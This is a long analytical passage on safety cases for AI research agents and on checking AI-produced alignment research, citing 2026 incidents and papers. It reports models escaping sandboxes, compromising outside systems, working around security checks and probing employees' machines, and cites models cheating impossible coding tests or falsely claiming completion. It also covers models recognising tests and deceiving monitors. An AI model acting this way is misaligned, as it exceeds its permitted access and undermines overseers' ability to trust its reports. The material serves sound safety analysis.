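Companies rely more on a model's tendencies as its access grows. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company depends heavily on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once employees and customers use the model. Anthropic's own case also depends heavily on tendencies. It considers unnoticed, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", but thinks safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had it.

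### One agent with four kinds of access

Suppose a team gives the sycophancy agent more access in four steps. At first the agent can only read a fixed archive and return text to a researcher. It could still repeat dangerous information from the archive, or slant its summary because of an instruction hidden in a document. The team should check that the agent's tools cannot write files or open connections, and plant a few hidden instructions to see whether the agent follows them. With these tools, the agent can do little direct harm whatever its tendencies. The team should withdraw permission if the agent manages to change or contact anything, and repeat the checks after replacing the model, the archive or the tools.

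Web search lets the agent send information out as well as bring it in. A query can reveal private work, some websites carry out actions when a program visits them, and anybody can publish a page with instructions aimed at agents. Before allowing searches, the team should test this particular agent against hidden instructions, and leave a fake secret among its files to check that it never appears in outgoing traffic. Test results for the underlying model are of limited use. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did as well as or better than Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test reported, but this comparison doesn't show how often an agent with different tools will fail. If the agent contacts an unapproved site, leaks the secret or obeys a planted instruction, the team should end its web access. A team can avoid most of these problems by giving the agent a survey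 written beforehand instead of web access.

Several of the 2026 incidents involved the next step, running code in isolation. The agent could break out of the sandbox, use up shared computing power or alter the program that scores it. The red team should attack the sandbox with a model at least as capable as the agent, for at least as long as a real run would last. OpenAI's long-running model once needed an hour to find a weakness, so a ten-minute test would have missed it. The team should also stage violations to measure how many the monitor catches, and practise stopping a run.

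An attempt to leave the sandbox should end the permission even if it fails. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi similarly criticizes OpenAI's training guidelines, arguing that the company should count an incident from the moment a model intends or attempts something, even if safeguards prevent it. This is sensible because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model's tendencies as well as the barrier.

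When an agent trains other models, stopping it does not undo its work. A flaw in the training data it writes can persist in the model trained on it, and that model may later produce data for a third. Chen and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. A team should record every example, train a comparison model without the agent's data, and use a separate auditor to look for changes that nobody asked for.

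The team will need the records if something goes wrong later. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants developers to be able to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading answers, and remove the effects. If anyone finds a serious fault in the agent, even months later, the agent should lose its permission to train models, and the team should stop using every model trained on the agent's output until the team has checked them. The permission should cover only student models that stay in isolation. A student more capable than its teacher needs its own safety case before anyone gives it wider access.

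### Incidents and decisions in 2026

OpenAI's July post describes how the company judged its long-running model, which had recently disproved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. In one internal test, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. It found a real improvement, then got out of its sandbox and published the result on a public website, as the project's general instructions told participants to do. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and several later records cite it. The run was unsafe even though the research was good, and it shows that a developer may be unable to take back what an agent has published.

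In another test, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and worked around a security check. Each step looked acceptable on its own, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. The company also suspended access to the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, which it had been bad at. This matters for a safety case because an agent with no hidden aim can still break a rule it has lost track of.

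To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be low in severity. In one of those, the model explored its user's other machines and tried unsuccessfully to reach some of other employees' machines. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. This is fairly weak evidence for wider access, because the post gives no detection rate and a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour. It is a more reasonable basis for limited access that the company can withdraw.

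The best-known incident also happened in July, during cybersecurity tests. OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that its models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed the models to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. Gathering evidence for a safety case can therefore itself be dangerous, and tests of a model's abilities need their own limits on access. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also reached real organisations during evaluations.

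OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the largest planned run stayed on hold while the company trained smaller models to gather evidence of alignment and test its safeguards. Staff also had to pause any activity that triggered a serious alert unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

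Isolation failed again on 20 September, when a configuration fault gave a model in training limited internet access and the model contacted an outside chatbot. The monitor worked this time. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and admits it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, they apply to training, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

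OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra that month. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal*, which thezvi quotes, that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It was also more likely to push ahead without permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. Both faults would matter a great deal in a research agent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the decision as routine, and the company hoped to train the same base model further. Anthropic's safety argument relies partly on experience with its earlier models, and GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such evidence can mislead because a new model may behave worse than the last one.

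Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same month, with the best results so far on its automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model is much less likely than recent ones to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its limits. Anthropic still kept its overall risk rating at "low". Three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the recent incidents had made it less certain. Keeping the rating there seems right, since good results in simulations do not cancel out failures on real systems.

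OpenAI resumed training its most capable models on 1 October, without live internet access. By November, every research job that used one of its models as an agent needed an approved safety case, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. A central service called Control Room can stop a job within 35 seconds, and a monitoring model can trigger the stop without waiting for a person. If the service fails, frontier research models stop producing output until it recovers.

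On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed limits. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values would be hard for laboratories to compare and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also stays the same when a developer gives a model internet access, so it could not replace a judgement about a particular use.

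### Models that recognise tests

One objection applies to all evidence about tendencies: a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 2% chance of having a dangerous tendency, and that a model without one always passes the tests. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance to about 0.2%. If most dangerous models recognise the tests and behave well, so that the tests catch only 20%, a pass lowers it to about 1.6%. More tests of the same kind would help little, because a model that recognises one would probably recognise the others.

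Developers accept much of this. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its risk assessment. Its tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. OpenAI's September guidelines call for developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set levels at which training must stop. The guidelines also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade it, so that training does not teach the model to conceal its plans from the monitor.

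OpenAI's main reply is that test conditions will never perfectly match real use, so companies should also release a model to a few users, watch it closely and be ready to withdraw it. With the long-running model, this revealed problems that OpenAI's tests had missed, but only after the model had done something wrong. Limited release is therefore a good way to discover mistakes only if people can repair the damage. A closely monitored trial might also fail to reveal problems in a model that behaves well whenever it expects somebody to be watching.

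Many failures in 2026 appeared during tests and training, so models do not always behave well in tests, even when they can recognise them. We cannot tell from those cases how many failures the tests missed. A team can make this uncertainty matter less by limiting the agent's access enough that the safety case would hold even if the agent's good behaviour in tests were misleading.

### Who decides

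At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The September guidelines add more checks for training runs. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto. A newly discovered problem that might invalidate the safety case should trigger a plan to pause every affected run.

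These rules give critics a formal role, but everybody involved works for a company that loses time and money when it pauses. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 because he thought AI companies were not being careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi quotes his argument that companies need a change of culture as well as new rules. California has since sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general alleges in the lawsuit that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a "loss of control".

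Outside reviewers have less incentive to approve a run, but they often see less of the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument on behalf of METR, an evaluation organisation. They worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in an argument but cannot check whether the evidence is accurate.

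The agreements that OpenAI signed in November with Apollo Research, METR and two other evaluators go further. Evaluators can see some unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems, and Apollo will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

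Reviewers with good evidence can still disagree about where a threshold lies. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up AI research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still concluded that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its threshold for automating such work, a decision that thezvi disputes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. METR's estimate was for a different internal model of similar ability. Two months earlier, Anthropic had cited the lack of a sustained doubling in the pace of development as evidence that Opus 5.5 was well short of replacing its researchers. METR's estimate is too imprecise to show whether the true figure is above 2, and the company that wants to use the model currently decides what to do about that uncertainty.

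## Checking research that an AI system has produced

A research agent can be safe to run and still reach a wrong conclusion that looks right. Suppose the agent working on sycophancy follows every rule and reports a training method that raises a small model's scores on three benchmarks. A reviewer reads the code, repeats the training and gets the same scores. However, in every benchmark conversation the model starts with a correct answer and the user argues for a wrong one. The model has learned to ignore all objections, so it also keeps its answer when the user correctly points out a mistake.

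Wei Dai, who writes about AI on the forum LessWrong, describes two ways handing alignment research to AI could go wrong. The AI may put more effort into appearing to succeed than into succeeding, or it may try hard and make "innocent" mistakes because the problem is too difficult for it. Dai suspects the innocent mistakes could be the more serious danger. People can already see models cutting corners on fairly easy tasks, but they have no such warning when a wrong solution looks good to both them and the AI.

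In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute develop this worry into a detailed argument. They examine a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people establish that the next generation is safe. Each round produces an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is high enough, the developer puts the new agent to work on the next round. If the estimate is wrong, the developer may release a dangerous system while believing it to be safe.

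A system with hidden aims might also sabotage its research, but Bowkis and colleagues set that possibility aside because honest mistakes are enough for their argument. They also set aside the case in which nobody finds a way to align the next agent, since the researchers would then at least know they had failed.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In 2024, Jan Leike distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. Proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment are both crisp tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result, as they often do about the implications of a research paper.

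Some fuzzy tasks are easy to check. Most people can see whether a photo contains a bus, even if they couldn't write down a rule for recognising one. Bowkis and colleagues focus on fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically flawed, which they call hard to supervise. Their example is the luminiferous aether, the substance that 19th-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity.

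Systematic errors matter more than random errors, which tend to cancel out across reviewers. If 25 reviewers each have a 60% chance of being right and judge independently, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each reviewer's chance to 40%, the majority is right only about 15% of the time, and adding reviewers makes the result worse.

Bowkis and colleagues claim that alignment research contains many tasks of this kind. Capabilities researchers can usually measure what they want to improve. Alignment researchers want to know what a very capable model would do if it had the chance to cause serious harm, but they can't safely give it that chance. They rely instead on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and signals from inside the network. Somebody has to judge what these substitutes show about how the very capable model would behave,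 combine the evidence, and decide which lines of research deserve more resources.

Work that looks crisp involves similar judgements. An agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to interpret the answers. In the sycophancy example, the training and scoring were crisp, but the mistake was in a fuzzy judgement about what the benchmarks measured.

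People currently make most of the important judgements, because they set the targets and assemble the safety assessments. Bowkis and colleagues expect this to change as agents begin to propose their own research directions and measures of success. Human researchers would then be like a funding body that reviews the work it has paid for.

### Why errors in AI research may be harder to find

Human researchers also make mistakes on fuzzy tasks, so Bowkis and colleagues' argument needs a further premise that reviewers will find mistakes harder to spot in AI research than in human research.

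Developers train models on human approval, which can make the models' research seem to improve more than it has. For example, a batch of AI-written papers might contain 100 errors, 80 of them obvious and 20 subtle. If reviewers catch 95% of the obvious errors and 25% of the subtle ones, they find 81 and miss 19. The developer then trains the model until it stops making obvious errors. The next batch has only the 20 subtle errors, of which the reviewers find 5 and miss 15. Only 4 fewer errors get through than before, but the reviewers may conclude that the research has improved enormously because they found 5 errors instead of 81.

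AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers who are used to human work might not think to check the file name. Agents can also produce far more research than people can review carefully, and solutions for very advanced AI might depend on arguments that no human can follow. If agents designed their own measures of alignment, a flaw in a measure would affect every later study that tried to improve results on it.

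Some of these reasons are stronger than others. An unfamiliar kind of mistake can be easy to find once people know about it. For example, a program can detect invented references by looking them up. The effect of training on approval is better supported. In Ye and Benton's experiment, a model's scores from a weak grader rose during training while a stronger grader's scores for the same work fell.

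Bowkis and colleagues also cite test results for models released in spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These results show that models will misreport success, particularly on hard tasks. They don't measure how many errors reviewers miss, because the testers knew the tasks were impossible and so caught every false claim. Bowkis and colleagues do not directly compare undetected errors in human and AI research, and conclude only that AI research could contain more of them after review.

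### Tasks that are unsafe to verify

In most sciences, errors eventually come to light when other researchers build on a result, something fails to work, and they go back and find the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues note that this process works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology. In alignment, researchers could find the mistake too late, when a dangerous system is already in use.

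*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Charlie Griffin, 2026) explains the problem as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. For example, the most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, but if it fails, they may already be dead. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

Griffin thinks work on AI capabilities has options between these extremes. A developer could train an AI to make money in a virtual trading account, then in a real one, and finally by raising the value of a whole company by any legal means. Each step measures profit more directly and carries more financial and legal risk, but even at the last step a reckless company could probably learn from several attempts. Research ideas that are hard to judge directly also get tested, because they eventually lead to better or worse benchmark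 scores. Griffin claims only that the developer can get this feedback safely, not that the resulting AI would be safe.

Alignment may have no such middle ground. Nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the catastrophe and correct the training. The safe alternative is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, which has the weakness that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Griffin contributed substantially to the core of their paper, so their agreement with him is not independent support.

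The argument is much weaker for the failures that agents worked on in 2026. A company can release a less sycophantic model to a few hundred users, find that it won't accept corrections, and withdraw it with little harm. The tasks that are unsafe to verify concern systems capable of irreversible damage. How much this matters depends on what researchers can learn about those systems from today's models. Griffin identifies this as one of the main points of disagreement. Another is whether capabilities will grow gradually. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, the failures of one generation are a fairly good test of the methods for the next. After a sudden jump, the most recent safe test might be a poor guide.

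### Ten papers that share an assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each provide evidence that a new agent is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. They give no figures for how much this shared assumption could affect the assessment.

Suppose a safe model always gives a reassuring result, and a scheming model gives one half the time. Before reading the papers, the developer considers the two possibilities equally likely. All ten papers reassure. By Bayes' rule,

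P(scheming | ten reassuring papers) = *L* / (*L* + 1)

where *L* is the probability that a scheming model would produce ten reassuring papers. The 1 is the same probability for a safe model. If the papers are independent, *L* = 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, and the probability of scheming falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that all ten papers would then reassure whatever the model was like. In that case

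*L* = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.201

and the probability of scheming is about 17%, some 170 times higher.

| Reassuring papers | Probability of scheming if the papers are independent | Probability with a 20% chance of a false shared assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 38% |
| 3 | 11% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 17% |
| 100 | practically zero | 17% |

If the papers share an assumption, the last 90 add almost nothing. This weakens the case for a plan whose main advantage is that agents can write many papers.

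To correct for the problem, a reader has to discount the papers as a group, because trusting each paper less is not enough. Taken alone, each paper has a 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% chance of being reassuring when the model is scheming, and could report this figure correctly. But multiplying the ten figures together gives 0.6¹⁰, which leads to a probability of scheming of about 0.6%, still far below 17%.

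Varying the assumptions helps more. If five papers rest on one assumption and five on another, and each assumption has an independent 20% chance of being false, the probability of scheming is about 5%. Testing the original assumption also helps. If new evidence reduced the chance that it was false from 20% to 2%, the probability of scheming would drop to about 2% without any more papers on the model.

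All of these results depend on knowing which assumptions the papers share and how likely those assumptions are to be false. Some links between papers are obvious, such as the use of the same technique. Others come from agents that share weights and training data, or from biases shared by human reviewers. The links can also change. Before the 2008 financial crisis, analysts estimated how likely mortgages were to fail together using data from years in which house prices had only risen, and their estimates became useless when prices fell. In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, a new agent learns to interfere with its own training, and every paper that had ruled this out fails at once.

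### Carlsmith's case for trying

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), is more optimistic about much of this work. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" domains, they check whether a measurement has improved. In what he calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and whether the interpretation fits the data, but they can settle many disputes with further experiments or mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue. Even a conceptual breakthrough can count as normal science, as Carlsmith says Einstein's theory of relativity does, because people could check its mathematics and predictions.

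He classes most experimental alignment research as normal science, where people have a good record of recognising progress. AI models are also unusually convenient to study. An alignment researcher can look inside a model, change one part and quickly rerun the experiment, whereas a neuroscientist has limited access to a living brain. Companies have strong commercial reasons to fix the general problem, because an agent that flatters its users or cheats on tests is also poorly suited to drug research.

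Carlsmith doesn't rely entirely on other fields to solve the problem of checking AI research. If a training run fails, the team loses money and tries again, but it may not get another attempt if a safety case is flawed. Solutions developed for biology might also arrive after the most dangerous period of AI development has begun.

He also points out that people usually consider where a piece of work came from when they judge it. A detective may believe a suspect's detailed alibi partly because it is consistent and partly because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. Researchers can likewise study how an agent behaves across many tasks and what happens inside it, then use this to decide how far to trust work they can't fully check. This is useful against deception but less so against innocent mistakes, because good evidence that an agent is honest doesn't show that it is right.

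Carlsmith worries more about conceptual research, which includes theories of agency, overall safety strategies and descriptions of threats that nobody can test yet. Philosophers, forecasters and political thinkers often disagree for a very long time, and he doubts that human evaluation is reliable enough there. Dai, in a comment collected in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*, gives this obstacle more weight, arguing that AI could help with the parts of alignment that are easy to verify, but alignment as a whole would still have to wait for the parts that are philosophically confusing and hard to verify. Dai was discussing controlled but misaligned systems, but the point about verification also applies to honest ones.

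Carlsmith still wants people to try to automate alignment research, mainly because humans probably won't finish in time if AI greatly speeds up work on capabilities while safety research still depends on a small number of slow humans. He also argues that building an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who thinks people could build the superintelligence should think they could build the researcher. He is cautiously optimistic that building the researcher needs no major conceptual advance that experiments can't check. The automated researchers could then run experiments on better ways to evaluate conceptual work. Even if the project failed, it might produce evidence of danger that persuaded people to slow down.

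The two sides are closer than their titles suggest. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues accept that agents may do a lot of experimental work. The two sides disagree mainly about how much an experiment's value depends on the fuzzy judgements around it. The example of the stubborn model supports both views. Repeating the experiment would never have revealed the fault, as Bowkis and colleagues would predict. One further experiment in which the user is right would reveal it immediately, but somebody has to think of that experiment first.

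### Training on easier tasks

If people can't reliably judge the hardest research tasks, they could train agents on related tasks they can judge and hope the skill carries over. Suppose the task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Predicting the results of existing honesty tests is easier to judge, because the developer can score every prediction. An agent that becomes good at this may have learned what makes models behave honestly, which should help it design new tests.

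The weakness of this approach is that the agent learns about honesty only as the existing tests measure it. In the sycophancy example, an agent trained to predict benchmark scores would correctly predict a high score for the stubborn model, but it would not learn from its training that the score was misleading.

Carlsmith suggests using tasks of increasing difficulty to test whether a skill carries over to harder problems. If people can evaluate physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success at level 2 makes success at level 3 more likely. However, an agent could pass both levels by learning what is correct or by learning what experts will approve. These lead to the same answers as long as the experts are right, but to different answers at level 3, where the experts can no longer tell which answers are correct.

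Good performance on everyday fuzzy tasks is also weak evidence that a model will do well on research that is hard to check. Models write well, but people can recognise good writing and have trained models on those judgements. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that developers need either a much better theory of how training carries over or a better way to evaluate the hard tasks themselves.

### Breaking a judgement into parts

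Scalable oversight methods help people evaluate work they couldn't judge unaided. Many divide a hard question into easier ones. In AI debate, for example, two systems argue for opposite answers until they narrow the dispute to one step that a human judge can check.

Some parts will remain fuzzy. A safety assessment might depend on how much an experiment with a small, deliberately misaligned model reveals about a large one, and experts may disagree about that even when the question is phrased narrowly. Carlsmith doubts that a big team of untrained online workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if the work were split into small pieces and AI systems debated each one. He expects research at the level of human experts to be easier to evaluate than superhuman research. Bowkis and colleagues think dividing the question is still worthwhile if people judge the parts better than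 the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in alignment.

Recombining the answers is also difficult. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, so if every step holds, the conclusion follows. But the parts of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another, as with the ten papers. Safety engineers sometimes draw these dependencies as a network and calculate with it, but this works only for the dependencies they know about.

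Checking each part of a report also doesn't reveal what is missing. Every statement in the sycophancy report could be true even though the report never mentions conversations in which the user is right. If an AI reviewer suggests testing such conversations, a researcher can run that test, but a reply that nothing is missing gives the researcher nothing to check.

### Replaying finished projects and planting errors

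Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on research whose outcome is already known. A team would collect the notes, code and drafts from a finished project, give an agent everything up to a certain date, and compare how the agent and human researchers continue. The result must be newer than the agent's training data, or the agent may remember it. Kirgis and colleagues did something similar by giving agents the questions from two unpublished papers.

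This method tests judgement over a whole project, which ordinary benchmarks rarely do. Its answer key is the human researchers' conclusions, so an agent that finds a mistake in the original may lose marks. The method also uses projects that people were able to finish, so it provides few examples of the problems that matter most to Bowkis and colleagues, where human judgement fails and nobody has noticed.

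Another way to get a known answer is to use questions that experts can judge and other people can't. Researchers can then measure whether an oversight method helps non-experts reach the experts' answer. Carlsmith suggests holding back recent results in string theory and asking physicists from other fields to reproduce them with AI help. For conceptual work, he suggests writing philosophical arguments with deliberate, subtle mistakes and testing whether an oversight method helps people find them.

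Reviewers can also use planted errors to make a rough estimate of how many real errors they missed. Suppose a team hides 20 errors in a set of AI-written papers, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 6 real errors. If real errors are as likely to be found as planted ones, the 6 are 75% of the total, so there were 8 and the reviewers missed 2. If real errors are only half as likely to be found, there were 16 and the reviewers missed 10. The second estimate may be more realistic, because people can only plant the kinds of errors they can think of.

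### Condensing many papers into a few

When there are too many papers to read, Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture what the whole collection has established, which they call compactification. The agent could instead pick out the most important papers, but the reader would then have to trust its choice. To score the new studies, a second agent reads only those studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original papers. The more conclusions it predicts correctly, the higher the score.

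People could read five studies much more carefully than five hundred, and fewer studies have fewer hidden links between them. But the score measures whether the condensed version agrees with the original papers, not whether those papers are correct. If the papers all share a false assumption, a condensed version that repeats it will predict their conclusions very well. That version might still help if it states the assumption openly, because a human reader would then have a good chance of questioning it.

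### Checking a proposed connection

One of the agents in the August study suggested that a remedy for forgetting might also stop sycophancy training from damaging a model's general ability. This claim divides fairly well into parts. Programs can check the citations and search for earlier versions of the idea. A few short training runs would largely show whether the remedy works. Whether the two kinds of damage have the same cause is a fuzzy question, but the researcher can test the remedy without settling it, much as doctors could test fish oil without being sure how it worked.

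Checking a purely conceptual connection takes more judgement. For example, anyone who knows some statistics can check the algebra linking the optimizer's curse to Goodhart's law. But the practical advice depends on the claim that errors in a particular reward model are close to random, which is harder to check. Breaking the connection into parts at least shows the reader which ones need the most checking.

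A team could test how well an assistant judges connections in general by showing it two older papers and asking whether a proposed link between them held up. The team would need links that researchers tested after the model's training ended, which rules out Swanson's discoveries because they are in every current model's training data. The test would also need to include failed links, which people seldom publish, because otherwise an assistant could score well by approving everything.

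Condensing is useful when an assistant proposes many connections at once. If 50 of its suggestions depend on the assumption that "reward" means the same thing in economics and machine learning, a researcher should check that assumption before reading any of them.

### Checking a benchmark result

Suppose an agent reports that its method removes most of a model's deceptive behaviour on a benchmark, and the developer wants to use the method on its next model. The decision depends on a chain of claims, each of which assumes the earlier ones are true. The probabilities are invented.

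| Claim | How to check it | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| The reported score is accurate | Rerun the code | 99% |
| The method works on new questions | Use a held-out benchmark | 95% |
| The benchmark measures the deception that matters | Audits, other benchmarks and expert judgement | 70% |
| The result carries over to the next model | Tests on several larger models, then judgement | 60% |

The probability that the whole chain holds is about 40%. Even if further checks of the code could raise the first figure to 100%, the total would still be about 40%. An automated reviewer can do the first two checks easily and thoroughly, which may give an impression of rigour that the last two don't justify.

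The 2026 experiments are good material for replaying such judgements. One method did well on a prompt-injection benchmark but poorly on two others, and another worked on small models but made no clear difference to Claude Sonnet 4. A team could show an agent only the first result in each case and ask it to predict the others. Dozens of such cases would show whether the agent can distinguish real improvements from those that appear on only one test, at least for models that people can still evaluate.

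A developer could also condense these studies. Nearly all the proposals in the August sycophancy run were variations on one idea, so a few careful experiments could probably represent most of them. But Chen and colleagues used the same auditing tool for all ten failures. If its judge model tends to miss a certain kind of deception, the mistake could affect every audit and any summary based on them. At least one of the condensed experiments should therefore use a different measure, such as ratings from people who read a sample of the conversations without knowing which model produced them.
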